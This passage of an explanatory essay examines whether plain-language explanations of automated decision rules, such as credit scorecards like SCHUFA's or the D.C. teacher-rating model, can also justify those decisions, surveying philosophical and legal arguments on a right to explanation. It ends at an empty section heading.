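# Intuitive explanations as justifications of automated decisions

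## Decision rules, explanations and justifications

Lenders, employers and public agencies use computer systems to decide who gets a loan, an interview or a benefit. People who are turned down often want to know why. One proposed safeguard is an intuitive explanation, which describes the rule behind the decision plainly enough that they, and anyone else with a stake in the decision, can judge whether the rule is defensible. Such an explanation would both show how the system reached its result and let people judge whether the result was acceptable. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether one account can do both, and their disagreement depends on a few distinctions that people tend to blur when they talk about "giving reasons".

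### Decision rules

A decision rule turns facts about a person into an outcome. Many decision rules take the form of a scorecard, in which each fact earns some points and the total has to reach a pass mark. Take an imaginary lender that scores applicants on three criteria and lends to those with 70 points or more:

| Criterion | Points if met | Points if not met |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 40 | 15 |
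| Debt below 35% of income | 30 | 10 |
| At least three years at one address | 20 | 5 |

Ana applies for a loan. She has no missed payments, her debt is 40% of her income, and she has lived at her address for one year. Her score is 40 + 10 + 5 = 55, and the lender rejects her application.

Real scorecards can look much like this one. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau, now rates consumers on a scale from 100 to 999 by adding up points for twelve criteria. According to PwC Legal, the previous method drew on about 250 data points. One of the twelve, time at the current address, is close to Ana's third criterion. SCHUFA gives 0 points to anyone who moved in within the past seven months and the maximum of 94 after twenty years.

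*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a book on fairness and machine learning, describes three ways to make such rules. People can write the rule by hand, as when officials agree on the conditions for a benefit and programmers translate those conditions into software. An organisation can also use machine learning, which extracts patterns from examples, to imitate its staff's past decisions; a school might train a model on essays that its teachers have already graded. Or the organisation can choose something to predict, such as whether a borrower will repay, and fit a rule to the records of earlier borrowers. People also choose which facts this kind of rule may use, but how much each fact counts depends largely on the data. Ana's scorecard could have been made in any of these ways and would look the same.

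Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, put the predictive kind of rule in exact terms. Let x stand for the facts the lender has about an applicant. The lender cannot observe whether she will repay, so it estimates the probability that someone with those facts repays, written p̂(x). It also chooses a threshold τ between 0 and 1. The rule is then:

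approve if p̂(x) > τ, and otherwise refuse.

A decision made with this formula can go wrong in several ways. The lender's record of the facts may contain mistakes, and the estimate may be off. Even a perfect estimate is only a probability, so some people who would have repaid will fall below the threshold. If τ is 0.9, the lender rejects applicants with an 88% chance of repaying, and if the estimates are right, about 88 in every 100 of them would have repaid. Whether that is too many cannot be determined from the data. Freiesleben and colleagues treat the choice of threshold as an ethical decision that the lender has to make. The pass mark on Ana's scorecard is the same kind of choice, and she would have got her loan if it had been set at 55.

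As the person affected, Ana has the most obvious claim to hear reasons. Other stakeholders also have claims: the groups to which refused applicants belong, the regulator that supervises the lender, a court that hears a complaint, and the public. They do not all need the same explanation. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, defines explaining as giving an audience information from which it can reach a justified understanding, and what achieves this depends on the audience's goals and abilities. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, notes that in credit scoring, an engineer looking for errors in a model can use its formulas and numerical weights, but a loan applicant usually cannot.

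Bureaucracies required officials to give reasons for their decisions long before software made such decisions. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, whom the fairness chapter quotes, traces this requirement to the fact that human decision makers are also hard to understand and prone to error.

### Four obstacles to understanding a rule

People who complain that they cannot understand an automated decision may have different problems in mind. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) adapts a taxonomy by Jenna Burrell to separate four of them: secrecy, lack of expertise, inscrutability and nonintuitiveness.

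Secrecy can cover the existence of a rule or only its content. Ana might not know that a scorecard decided her case, or she might know about the scorecard but never see the points. Firms sometimes withhold a rule to protect a trade secret or to prevent applicants from gaming it. Lazar gives the example of COMPAS, a scoring tool that informs decisions on pre-trial detention in the United States. Its owner, Northpointe, keeps the tool's workings secret. Disclosure removes this obstacle, at least in principle. Secrecy is not specific to computers, since a loan officer can also refuse to reveal a rule.

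If the lender publishes its source code but Ana cannot read it, the remaining obstacle is her lack of expertise. A programmer could read it for her, though Selbst and Barocas add that some training in programming may not be enough to understand a large system.

A rule is inscrutable when it is too complex for a person to understand, even with full disclosure and all the relevant training. Selbst and Barocas tie inscrutability to four mathematical properties. A rule is linear if each unit of an input changes the output by the same amount, which lets people extrapolate. It is monotonic if raising an input always moves the output in the same direction. It is continuous if a small change in an input brings only a small change in the output. The fourth property is the number of variables, because people can picture two or three on a graph but lose track of the interactions among dozens.

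These properties help or hinder simulatability, a term that Selbst and Barocas take from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. A rule is simulatable if a person can work out the correct outputs from the inputs in her head. She may be able to do this for the whole rule or only for part of it, knowing for instance that more debt lowers the score without knowing the rest.

Ana's scorecard is neither linear nor continuous in debt, since an applicant whose debt is 34% of her income earns 30 points and one at 36% earns 10. It is still easy to simulate. An applicant with a missed payment can score at most 15 + 30 + 20 = 65, so she never passes. An applicant with a clean record passes if she has either low debt or three years at her address. Those two sentences summarize the entire rule. A rule with several hundred interacting variables may have no such summary, in which case it is inscrutable.

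Selbst and Barocas concede that simulation is a thin notion of understanding, since someone can apply a rule perfectly without knowing why it is the way it is. Their last obstacle, nonintuitiveness, arises when people can follow a rule but can't think of a sensible explanation for the relationship it rests on. The legal scholar Paul Ohm imagines marketers who choose which shoes to advertise to someone based on the fruit she eats at breakfast. This rule is neither hidden nor complicated, but nobody can see why breakfast fruit should have anything to do with shoes.

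Selbst and Barocas take a real example of credit scoring from a 1980 article by Winnie Taylor. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months received 39 points. Those who had stayed between six months and about a year and a half received 30, and those who had stayed between a year and a half and about three and a half years received 27. No score reached 39 again before seven and a half years. Selbst and Barocas present this scorecard as an example of complexity, and a system full of such criteria would be hard to hold in mind. But the address criterion by itself is a short list that anyone can look up. The list doesn't include a reason why staying at the same address should count against a person for years and then start to count in her favour.

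A rule can fail to be monotonic and still make intuitive sense. Under the new German score, SCHUFA gives 0 points to a person whose oldest bank contract is less than three months old, 12 after one year, 23 after four, 49 after ten and 69 after twenty. A person with no bank contract gets 18. Opening a first account with an overdraft therefore lowers a customer's score by 18 points, and a year later she still has fewer points than when she had no account. This seems perverse without SCHUFA's explanation that a person who has no account cannot overdraw it. Whether or not that explanation is convincing, it gives the rule an intuitive rationale.

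Selbst and Barocas argue that decision rules can be nonintuitive even when they are based on causes rather than correlations. A lender that used only facts that cause default could still end up with such rules, because the causes of human behaviour are often complex and surprising. A causal relationship established by careful experiments can be just as hard to reconcile with common sense as a correlation that machine learning finds in old records.

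### Three questions about a rule

Suppose the first three obstacles are gone, and perhaps the fourth as well. Ana has the scorecard in front of her and can work through it. She may still want to know three things.

If she asks what the rule is, the lender can answer in full by giving her the table, the pass mark and the sum that comes to 55.

She may ask why it is the rule, including why her address counts at all, why the line falls at three years and not two, and who chose 70. The answers depend on the scorecard's history, which the table doesn't include. An analyst may have found that past borrowers who had recently moved defaulted more often, or a manager may have guessed that they would. Or the points may reproduce the habits of loan officers who distrusted newcomers. This history can be hard to recover when people write rules by hand. In a study by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, reported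 in the fairness chapter, housing authorities ranked veterans above households with particularly heavy rents and rarely stated their reasons. A lender that fits a rule to data has to name a target, so at least that part of its purpose is on record.

She may also ask whether the rule is a good one, which true and complete answers to the other questions may not settle. In an example from the same chapter, a coach always picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. Every runner can understand the rule, and the coach may openly admit to inventing it on a whim, but it does nothing to put fast runners on the team. A rule can also serve its owner's purpose very well and still be bad, because the purpose is objectionable or because the people it refuses bear too much of the burden. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) divide the justification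 of a model into an epistemic part, which concerns whether its outputs are reliable, and a moral part, which includes fairness, legitimacy and the welfare of those it affects. They regard reliability as a precondition for the moral part, but reliability alone clearly does not justify a model.

In the dispute over the German credit score, SCHUFA and its critics both know what the rules are but disagree about whether they make sense and whether they are fair. SCHUFA calls the score the first completely transparent one in the world. It publishes the points, and for the address criterion it also explains that, statistically, people who have lived at an address for only a short time run a higher risk of payment difficulties. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), collects complaints that reached advice centres between March and May 2026.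 One person asked what his flat had to do with his finances. Another objected that the criterion for the age of the oldest credit card, which is worth up to 81 points, rewards people for living on credit. SCHUFA regards a credit card as a sign of the bank's confidence and holds that only time can show whether the customer handles it responsibly.

These complaints are weak evidence of how common the reaction is, because vzbv selected striking cases and warns that nobody can infer frequencies from them. Some of the complaints also concern a lack of information. Publishing a rule does not guarantee that each person learns how it applied to them, and several people could not find out which criteria had lowered their score and received only general replies when they asked.

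### Explanation and justification

An explanation describes what a rule is or how it produced a result, whereas a justification gives reasons why the rule or the result is right or acceptable. When the lender tells Ana that her debt and her brief time at her address left her 15 points short, it has explained the refusal but has not yet given her any reason to think the refusal was right.

People use the word "reason" for both explanations and justifications. Philosophers of action distinguish motivating reasons, the considerations that an agent takes to favour what she does and that guide her in doing it, from normative reasons, which really do favour it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* suggests testing for normative reasons by asking what a well-informed, impartial observer would judge. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry under the same title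 describes a man, Galahad, who keeps working at something pointless because of false beliefs and crazy desires. These completely explain his behaviour, but nothing justifies it. Similarly, a lender that says "We gave you 5 points because you moved last year" may be truthfully reporting the reason on which it acted, even if that is a poor reason for refusing anybody a loan.

Górski applies the distinction to credit scoring using two terms from the philosophy of science: the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a conclusion) and the context of justification (how she defends it). People expect a judge to justify a decision with the facts of the case, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not with a record of her brain activity. A judge who relied on an expert witness can't merely report that the expert decided the matter, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit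 score should meet the same standard. He concludes that technical explanations of a model, however accurate, don't give a refused applicant a justification.

It is less clear how far a justification may depart from how the decision was actually made. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, says that a justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe the process that led to it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), a paper on reason-giving in law, treats the explanation as one part of the justification. Suppose Ana lost her job the day before she applied, which the scorecard does not record. On Miller's definition, the lender could justify the refusal by her unemployment even though it played no role. The decision might well be right, but neither Ana nor the next applicant would learn anything about the rule the lender applied. A lender could also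 refuse people on one ground and defend the refusal on another. It loses this freedom when it must defend the rule itself and not only a single result, because nobody can show that a rule is acceptable without first establishing what it is. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what organisations should record about their decisions, similarly argues that a person cannot contest a rule that no one wrote down.

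Some writers do not separate explanation from justification. Lazar counts an appeal to justifying reasons as a "normative" explanation, as opposed to a causal one. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021), a workbook for organisations that use such systems, goes further and describes justifying a result to the individual as the main aim of explaining it. That may be a sensible aim, but an explanation alone does not achieve it. Suppose the lender tells Ana that recent movers default more often. This explains why the address criterion is in the scorecard. It justifies the criterion only together with a further premise, roughly that a lender may mark people down for anything that predicts default. No amount of detail about the scorecard can establish that premise. A listener who already finds it natural to distrust people who move a lot may assume it without noticing. Selbst and Barocas argue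 that explanations are usually mistaken for justifications in this way, with intuition as the "unacknowledged bridge" between them.

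## The argument that fairness requires a justification to the people affected

A lender that tells Ana how her score came to 55 has explained its decision but has not defended the scorecard. Several philosophers argue that institutions like this lender owe people a defence as well. One way to set out the argument uses three premises:

1. Some institutions decide important matters by rules that people cannot escape.
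2. Such treatment is fair only if the institution can defend the rule with reasons that the affected people can assess.
3. They can assess those reasons only if someone tells them the rule and its rationale in terms they understand.

If all three are true, fairness requires an intelligible justification.

The argument does not cover a book club that picks its members by a secret rule, because anyone the club turns away can join another or do without. It also requires only that Ana be able to judge the lender's reasons, not that she agree with them.

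The second premise has to concern real people. If it were enough that a perfectly informed observer could assess the reasons, the lender could keep them secret and still treat Ana fairly. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that there is a right to an explanation, but she also rejects the idea that an explanation need only be available in principle. Explanations are supposed to do good because people can actually get and use them.

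### Informed self-advocacy

Several later writers respond to the version of the argument in Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2021). She begins with Josef K., the protagonist of Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the police arrest. Nobody tells him the charge or the rules of the court, and a year later the authorities execute him. In her terms, Josef K. lacks informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent his interests and values to the people who decide about him and to pursue those interests within the institution's rules.

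Informed self-advocacy covers three abilities, which she calls representation, agency and accountability. Representation is the ability to influence what the rules are, for instance by commenting on a proposed regulation. Agency is the ability to plan around the rules, often over years, as when someone collects the qualifications for a post. Accountability is the ability to get mistakes and unfairness put right afterwards. Planning depends on accountability, because Ana has little reason to stay three years at one address to earn 20 points if the lender may record the wrong address and never correct it.

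Vredenburgh ties the interest in these abilities to institutions that are both hierarchical and non-voluntary. In a hierarchy, some people have authority over others, and officials know the rules while applicants know their own circumstances. Officials may therefore abuse their power, or make poor rules in good faith because they do not know what people need. An institution is non-voluntary if people cannot avoid its power over them, or if it distributes goods so important that people cannot realistically go without them. A bank can therefore be non-voluntary even though nobody forces Ana to apply.

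She argues that treatment within such institutions is fair and legitimate only if people can advocate for themselves. A state may punish someone for breaking a law only if he had the chance to obey it, which he doesn't have if the law is secret. A competition for scarce places is fair only if the competitors are about equally able to meet the criteria, which they cannot be if some know the criteria and others have to guess.

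An important interest must meet further conditions to ground a right. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision makers may do, and she sets three conditions for it. The limit must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat. It must protect that interest better than the alternatives would. The burden it imposes must be tolerable, meaning that nobody who bears it could reasonably reject the arrangement. Her argument covers opaque bureaucracies as well as opaque algorithms, since both pose such a threat.

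### What the institution would have to explain

Which explanation people have a right to depends on what they need to do with it. For representation and accountability, Vredenburgh asks for a "rule-based normative explanation", which states the relevant rule and the main reasons in its favour. Her example is the US Federal Communications Commission, which sought public comments in 2017 on repealing its net neutrality rules. If it had only asked whether internet providers should have to treat all data equally, many people would not have known what to consider. Agencies therefore publish their reasons along with a proposed rule, and the public can weigh those reasons against its own interests.

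This requirement is modest because the institution has to state its reasons but does not have to give ones that every citizen would accept. A lender could comply by telling Ana that it marks down recent movers because they default more often, and she would then know what to dispute.

For agency, Vredenburgh asks for a "rule-based causal explanation", which combines the rule with general facts about what causes the result the institution wants, such as the repayment of a loan. These facts are about people in general, not about how the computer processed one application. She thinks they also discourage gaming, because they encourage people to become better borrowers instead of acquiring whatever features the score measures. But if the scorecard rewards a long stay at one address, and a long stay does nothing to make people repay, advice on becoming a reliable borrower will not help Ana meet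 that criterion, so she also needs to know the rule.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that people only need evidence that something has gone wrong. Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him, though he was qualified. All the applications included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. His father filed a discrimination complaint because of the friend's remark, without any explanation from the employers. But his father was a retired lawyer, and most applicants who heard that they had scored "red" would not know that this might be grounds for a complaint. An applicant who learns that her credit score cost her a job also does not learn from this that the employer used the score as a proxy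 for trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful proxy.

### Whether the cost is tolerable

Vredenburgh considers a dilemma about cost. Tailoring an explanation to each person would require extensive records and a large staff, but a general account given to everyone might be too abstract to use. She proposes that institutions give only a high-level description of their rules and that people have free access to experts who can help them with it. An institution could keep using a complex system to make decisions and explain them with a simpler rule that approximates the system's outputs.

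An Australian scheme for detecting overpaid welfare benefits supports her claim that a high-level description can be enough. The scheme's algorithm spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If someone earned 2,000 dollars in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the rest, the algorithm assigned them 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those in which they had no income and were entitled to benefits. It therefore generated a debt that they did not owe. Once campaigns had made the method public, people could correct such mistakes without knowing the details of how the algorithm had handled their own cases.

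The free experts would do some of the work of caseworkers. When an Indiana pilot programme automated decisions on welfare eligibility, applicants received refusal notices that gave "failure to cooperate" as the reason. They could previously call a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing, but now they had nobody to call. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns of unfairness that no single applicant could detect.

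Vredenburgh cites existing legal duties to give reasons as evidence that institutions can bear the cost of explanations. These duties show that institutions can afford the explanations they already give, but they are weaker evidence that free experts would be affordable. She argues that the cost of these experts is tolerable but doesn't estimate it.

### The teacher-rating model in Washington

Vredenburgh introduces the problem of opaque algorithms with a case that is a good test of her proposal. In 2009, when only 8% of eighth graders in Washington, D.C., were performing at grade level in mathematics, the city set out to improve its schools. It introduced IMPACT, a teacher evaluation model developed by Mathematica Policy Research, and used the results to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could not find anyone to explain why the city had fired them.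 Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher whose colleagues had lost their jobs, asked how the city could justify using "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

The first premise fits the case reasonably well. A teacher might find work in another district, but she could not keep her job and opt out of the rating, and losing the job is a serious harm. She also lacked all three abilities that make up informed self-advocacy. She could not argue for a better measure, work towards a higher rating or show that her rating was wrong.

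A right to explanation would have given her part of this. Suppose the rating depended on how much her pupils' test results improved. A normative explanation would have stated this and given the city's reasons for thinking that improvement reflects good teaching. Teachers could then have objected that results also depend on what happens at home, or that one class is too small a sample. A causal explanation would have told them which ways of teaching tend to raise results. But if the city had mixed up two pupils' records, neither explanation would have revealed it. The teacher would have needed the data behind her own rating. Vredenburgh allows for more personal explanations in some settings where correcting mistakes matters more, and dismissal is surely a candidate. But the more of these explanations Vredenburgh requires, the less she can rely on the low cost of high-level descriptions.

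Bax considered the lack of an explanation a failure of justification in itself. Critics dispute this because a model that nobody could explain might still have identified weak teachers accurately.

### The argument from trust

Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, reach a similar conclusion from the idea of informed consent. When someone accepts a company's terms of service, she lets it process her data on the basis of what it has told her in advance. A company that uses machine learning cannot foresee which data the system will use or what the system will infer from them. It therefore cannot tell her everything that matters, and nobody could give valid consent if that required full information.

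Drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, Kim and Routledge compare a company's request for consent to a promise. The company invites people to trust that it will follow the rules even in situations that neither side can foresee. People can reasonably trust it only if there is some sign that it will answer for its conduct. Kim and Routledge argue that being ready to explain itself afterwards is such a sign, and they derive two rights from this.

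One is a right to a remedial explanation, held by people whom a system has harmed or wronged. When Apple launched a credit card with Goldman Sachs in August 2019, David Hansson received a credit limit twenty times higher than his wife Jamie's. The couple filed joint tax returns, and her credit score was better than his. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs stated that it did not base decisions on factors like gender. Kim and Routledge think these responses are not enough. Without knowing what happened, people cannot work out who must correct the harm or how, and a genuine apology includes an account of what went wrong.

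The other is a right to an updating explanation. People whose data a company uses have this right whether or not the company has harmed them. Trust should change with the evidence, so someone who agreed to a company's terms last year needs to know what it has since done with her data to decide whether to keep agreeing.

Kim and Routledge also show what an explanation after the decision could contain. In a simple model, the score is a weighted sum:

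y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Each x is a fact about the applicant, scaled so that the average is 0, and each β is that fact's weight. A generic explanation lists the facts with the largest weights. A specific explanation lists the facts with the largest products βx, because these moved this applicant's score the most. For example, suppose income has a weight of 3 and length of credit history has a weight of 1.5. An applicant with slightly below-average income (x = −0.2) and a very short credit history (x = −2) loses 0.6 points for income and 3 points for credit history. The generic explanation would list income first, but the short credit history lowered her score five times as much. Kim and Routledge add that a literal list of weights is inadequate if the model uses correlations in a way that effectively discriminates against women.

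The argument from trust covers people who have suffered no harm and have no decision to contest, but it is weakest for the institutions with the most power. Kim and Routledge accept that a right to explanation loses much of its basis where an institution does not need consent. A tax office, for example, does not need taxpayers to agree to its rules. They also first call the readiness to explain a unique form of assurance, but later say it is fitting and perhaps not the only one. If a promise of compensation could reassure people just as well, trust would not require an explanation. Kim and Routledge reply that compensation is not enough because people also need a way to find out whether a company has harmed them. But an independent auditor might find this out for them, and then the company would not have to explain anything to them directly.

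### Judging the rule by its outcomes

According to the second premise, a rule is fair only if the institution can defend it with reasons that people can assess. Taylor proposes evaluating automated decisions by their outcomes instead. She agrees that explanations would help people to check decisions for fairness, plan their lives and detect wider social harm, but she objects that the explanations they would need for these purposes are often unavailable.

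In one of Taylor's examples, a lender turns down a mortgage application and tells the applicant that her lack of long-term loan history made the difference. To judge whether this is fair, the applicant has to know why loan history counts. It may indicate that people use credit responsibly, or it may only correlate with being well off. The applicant needs reasons, and Taylor doubts that an automated system has any. She compares asking for them to asking a cloud why it rained. The company that uses the system may have reasons of its own, but companies often keep these secret. Taylor therefore recommends looking at the effects of the decisions. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object to it on that basis alone, without tracing the source of the problem inside the system. She compares this to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which concerns what women face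 rather than what misogynists think.

The point about reasons damages the argument less than it seems to, because the second premise concerns the reasons for having the rule. People chose what to predict, which data to use and where to set the pass mark, and those are the choices that need defending. Taylor herself accepts that if a secretive company became more open, people could reasonably ask it for its reasons. Her objection is stronger when the rule is so complex that even the company does not understand it. The company can then explain why it uses such a system, but it may be unable to explain why a particular fact counts against an applicant.

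Outcomes also need interpretation. If a lender refuses 40% of applicants who have recently moved and 20% of everyone else, those figures alone do not show whether its rule is unfair. Someone still has to give reasons for or against marking recent movers down. Outcomes can be among those reasons, since a lender that publishes its error rates and compares them with those of other rules has offered a defence that people can assess. But figures about all applicants do little to help Ana plan her next application, and Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve purposes such as autonomy.

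Some philosophers hold that even good outcomes would not be enough. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision makers have duties of consideration towards the people they decide about. Using automated systems sometimes violates these duties, which counts heavily against opaque systems. This supports the claim that an institution can wrong Ana by the way it reaches a decision. But it only partly supports the second premise, because a duty to consider someone's case properly does not by itself require telling her anything. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) comes closer to the premise by combining arguments about outcomes with arguments about fair procedure. It concludes that institutions should not let AI largely replace human decision making and leave people to check the outputs, but that they may use even opaque systems in other roles if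 they can still explain the decisions.

### When an arbitrary rule wrongs someone

If a lender has no good reason for its rule, the second premise implies that the lender treats applicants unfairly, at least if they cannot escape the rule. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that a single arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. They discuss fields such as hiring and lending, where no specific criteria bind the decision maker, and give the example of a manager who interviews only candidates with purple shoelaces.

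Creel and Hellman reach this conclusion by asking what people mean when they call a decision arbitrary. People may mean that it was unpredictable. Applicants want to be able to plan, but Creel and Hellman think applicants have a claim to predictability only in special circumstances, such as when the employer has promised to use certain criteria. People may also mean that no rule constrained the decision, but an algorithm is a set of rules. Or they may mean that the decision was unreasonable, but then they have to say whose interests it should have served. If a lender had a duty to serve the public or the applicant, it would do wrong by failing in that duty, whether or not its decision was arbitrary.

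The remaining complaint is that the rule serves the lender's own aims badly. An applicant who makes this complaint is in effect saying that the lender owes it to her to pursue its own profits more efficiently. Creel and Hellman see no reason to think the lender has such a duty. An employer who rejects someone because of her race does wrong her, but by acting for a bad reason rather than by lacking a good one.

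They do find some uses for explanations, which can reveal that a decision relied on forbidden grounds, show people what to improve and expose false data. However, none of these uses requires the rule itself to make sense.

Creel and Hellman take a different view when one rule governs a whole sector. They report that more than a third of the Fortune 100 companies use the same tool, HireVue, to screen job candidates. They imagine a system that learns from records in which the few graduates of Williams College all happened to be terrible employees, and so rejects other graduates of the college whatever their qualifications. If one employer uses it, those graduates lose one opportunity, but if most employers use it, they may be unable to find work in their field. Different systems can produce the same result if their developers train them on the same data. They argue that exclusion on this scale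 needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. Even a rule that works well may not be sufficiently justified, because the benefit to the companies may not outweigh the harm to the people they exclude.

Creel and Hellman propose randomness as a remedy. In their example, 1,000 people apply for a job and ten of them are qualified. One model identifies all ten except Juan, and another identifies all ten except Alice. If ten employers all use the model that misses Juan, all ten will overlook him. If each employer instead picks one of the two models at random when it considers him, the probability that all ten overlook him is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The employers lose no accuracy, because each model makes one mistake.

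The two positions can largely be reconciled. The argument from fairness concerns institutions that people cannot escape, and Creel and Hellman describe how several ordinary firms can together come to resemble such an institution. Vredenburgh similarly thinks that people need a personal explanation of any one credit score less in a society where banks must use several scoring models. But randomness challenges the conclusion that people need a justification, since it may give Juan a fair chance without anyone telling him anything. Randomness does not help an applicant whose file contains a mistake that every model relies on. Nor does it help someone whom all sensible models reject because of her debts. She cannot get a loan anywhere, for a reason that serves the lenders' interests, and she might well want to judge whether that reason is good enough.

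### Whether people need to hear the reasons themselves

Someone could accept that a fair rule needs a defence and still deny that the institution must present that defence to the people affected. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. They consider three possible rights: a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason (roughly, the requirement that a state justify its power in terms that citizens can accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of an entire system. They argue that each is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

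One reply, suggested by Kyle Behm's story, is that nobody can identify the rare cases in advance, and the people in them may be badly placed to notice that anything is wrong. A right can be worth having even if it seldom makes a difference, as long as respecting it is little burden the rest of the time. So the disagreement depends partly on how often explanations reveal errors that other safeguards miss, and on how much of a burden it is to provide explanations. Both sides can cite the Australian welfare scheme. People used the published method to correct their debts, but an auditor who compared a sample of the assigned incomes with real payslips could have found the same fault, perhaps before the government sent out any notices.

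Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) make a different objection to the claim that self-advocacy supports a right to explanation. They argue that to be useful for self-advocacy, an explanation must be reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that someone else can check it. Both requirements conflict with accuracy in what they call open-ended decision environments, where decision makers must discover the criteria rather than set them in advance.

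Eligibility for a benefit is usually not open-ended, because a legislature sets the conditions and officials apply them. Judging teachers is closer to what Cordasco and Véliz have in mind. An experienced head teacher may recognise good teaching without being able to list everything she responds to. If she has to give reasons that an outsider can check, she may rely on things that are easy to record, such as punctuality and test results, and her judgements may get worse. Cordasco and Véliz find this trade-off in human decisions and a structurally similar one in AI systems. They conclude that a general requirement to give "thick" explanations would systematically lower the quality of decisions, and that self-advocacy therefore cannot support a general right by itself.

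Vredenburgh would let institutions use a complex system to make decisions and a simpler rule to explain them. This keeps the decisions accurate but makes the explanations less reliable. If the simpler rule matches the system's decisions for 95% of 10,000 applicants, it gives a different result for the other 500. Some of those 500 will be refused and given an explanation based on a rule they would have passed under. Vredenburgh tolerates some inaccuracy in explanations when an institution distributes benefits such as jobs. When the stakes are high and it distributes harms or entitlements, she would rule out an opaque procedure that leaves people unable to learn how to comply with the rules, even if this makes the decisions somewhat less accurate.

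It may also be hard to show that explanations reduce accuracy in the environments where Cordasco and Véliz expect them to. A city needs an independent measure of good teaching to support the claim that an unexplained model rates its teachers more accurately. If it has one, it can at least tell the teachers what the measure is and how well the model does on it.

Cordasco and Véliz accept that institutions sometimes owe people thick explanations, for reasons of legality, fairness or trust. Their objection is therefore compatible with Kim and Routledge's argument and with a direct appeal to fairness. They are also closer to Vredenburgh than they might seem, since part of her case for self-advocacy is that institutions cannot be fair without it.

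### Whether machines face a stricter standard than people

Human decision makers often give poor reasons or none, so a critic may ask why software should have to do better. Taylor warns that a serious right to explanation would subject institutions to far more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever faced. Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of the right have no good grounds for demanding more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar matters in social and natural science policy.

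Vredenburgh can answer the charge of inconsistency, because her argument also applies to decisions made by people, such as the conviction of Josef K. If Ana may ask for the reasons behind a scorecard, she may also ask for the reasons behind a loan officer's rule of thumb, provided the officer has the same power over her. This removes the double standard by requiring people to explain their decisions too, which makes the right more burdensome overall. Taylor does not think the difficulty of such an overhaul is itself an objection, but she concludes that the case for the right has to be very strong.

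The philosopher Alex London, whom Taylor discusses, points out that doctors make many recommendations that have strong evidence behind them but no good explanation. He concludes that it would be a mistake to demand explanations of all automated clinical decisions. Yet a doctor who cannot say how a drug works can still tell a patient how often it helped and harmed people in trials, and the patient can assess that justification without understanding the mechanism. A lender could try to defend an inscrutable rule by its track record in the same way. But the patient and the doctor normally want the same result, and the patient can refuse the drug, whereas Ana and the lender want different things. A lender that reports few mistakes may be counting only the mistakes that cost it money.

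Some philosophers defend a stricter standard for machines. Taylor cites Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who would hold automated systems to a higher standard of transparency than human beings. Vredenburgh thinks the requirements should be at least as strict as those for people, because computer scientists already have tools that identify which criteria determined a decision and how much each counted. No comparable tool can read a loan officer's motives. Creel and Hellman's account of exclusion across a whole sector suggests another reason. One system can replace thousands of people who each had their own good and bad criteria. When one of those people refused an applicant on a whim, she could try another. But this reason applies only to some automated decisions, and it also applies to some human ones. A paper manual that every loan officer in a country had to follow would remove the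 applicant's second chance just as effectively, while a small lender's home-made scorecard would leave her free to go elsewhere.

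## Intuition as a test of whether a rule is justified

Even with a clear explanation of the scorecard, Ana still has to decide whether the rule is any good, and Selbst and Barocas think people in her position usually fall back on intuition. They don't consider this a mistake in itself, but they complain that people who call for explanations seldom notice how much they rely on intuition, which works far better for some rules than for others.

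### From a description to a verdict

Once the lender has told Ana what the address criterion on her scorecard is, she has to think of a reason why the pattern might hold, for instance that moving is expensive and leaves people short of money. Then she has to judge whether that reason makes it acceptable to mark someone down. She supplies both the reason and the standard for judging it herself, and if they come to mind at once, she may not realise that she has added anything.

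Scholars can make the same jump. In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), the legal scholar Pauline Kim writes that when people can see what drives a model, they can at least discuss whether relying on those factors is acceptable. Selbst and Barocas ask what such a discussion would consist of. The participants know which factors count, but to judge whether relying on them is acceptable, they must draw on what they already believe about them.

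Social scientists say a measure has face validity if it seems credible because it fits what people already understand about the subject. An anxiety questionnaire that asks how often someone worries has face validity, unlike one that asks for their favourite colour.

Selbst and Barocas also distinguish "nonintuitive" from "counterintuitive" findings. A counterintuitive finding contradicts what people expect, whereas a nonintuitive one is a finding they have no expectations about.

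### Asthma and pneumonia

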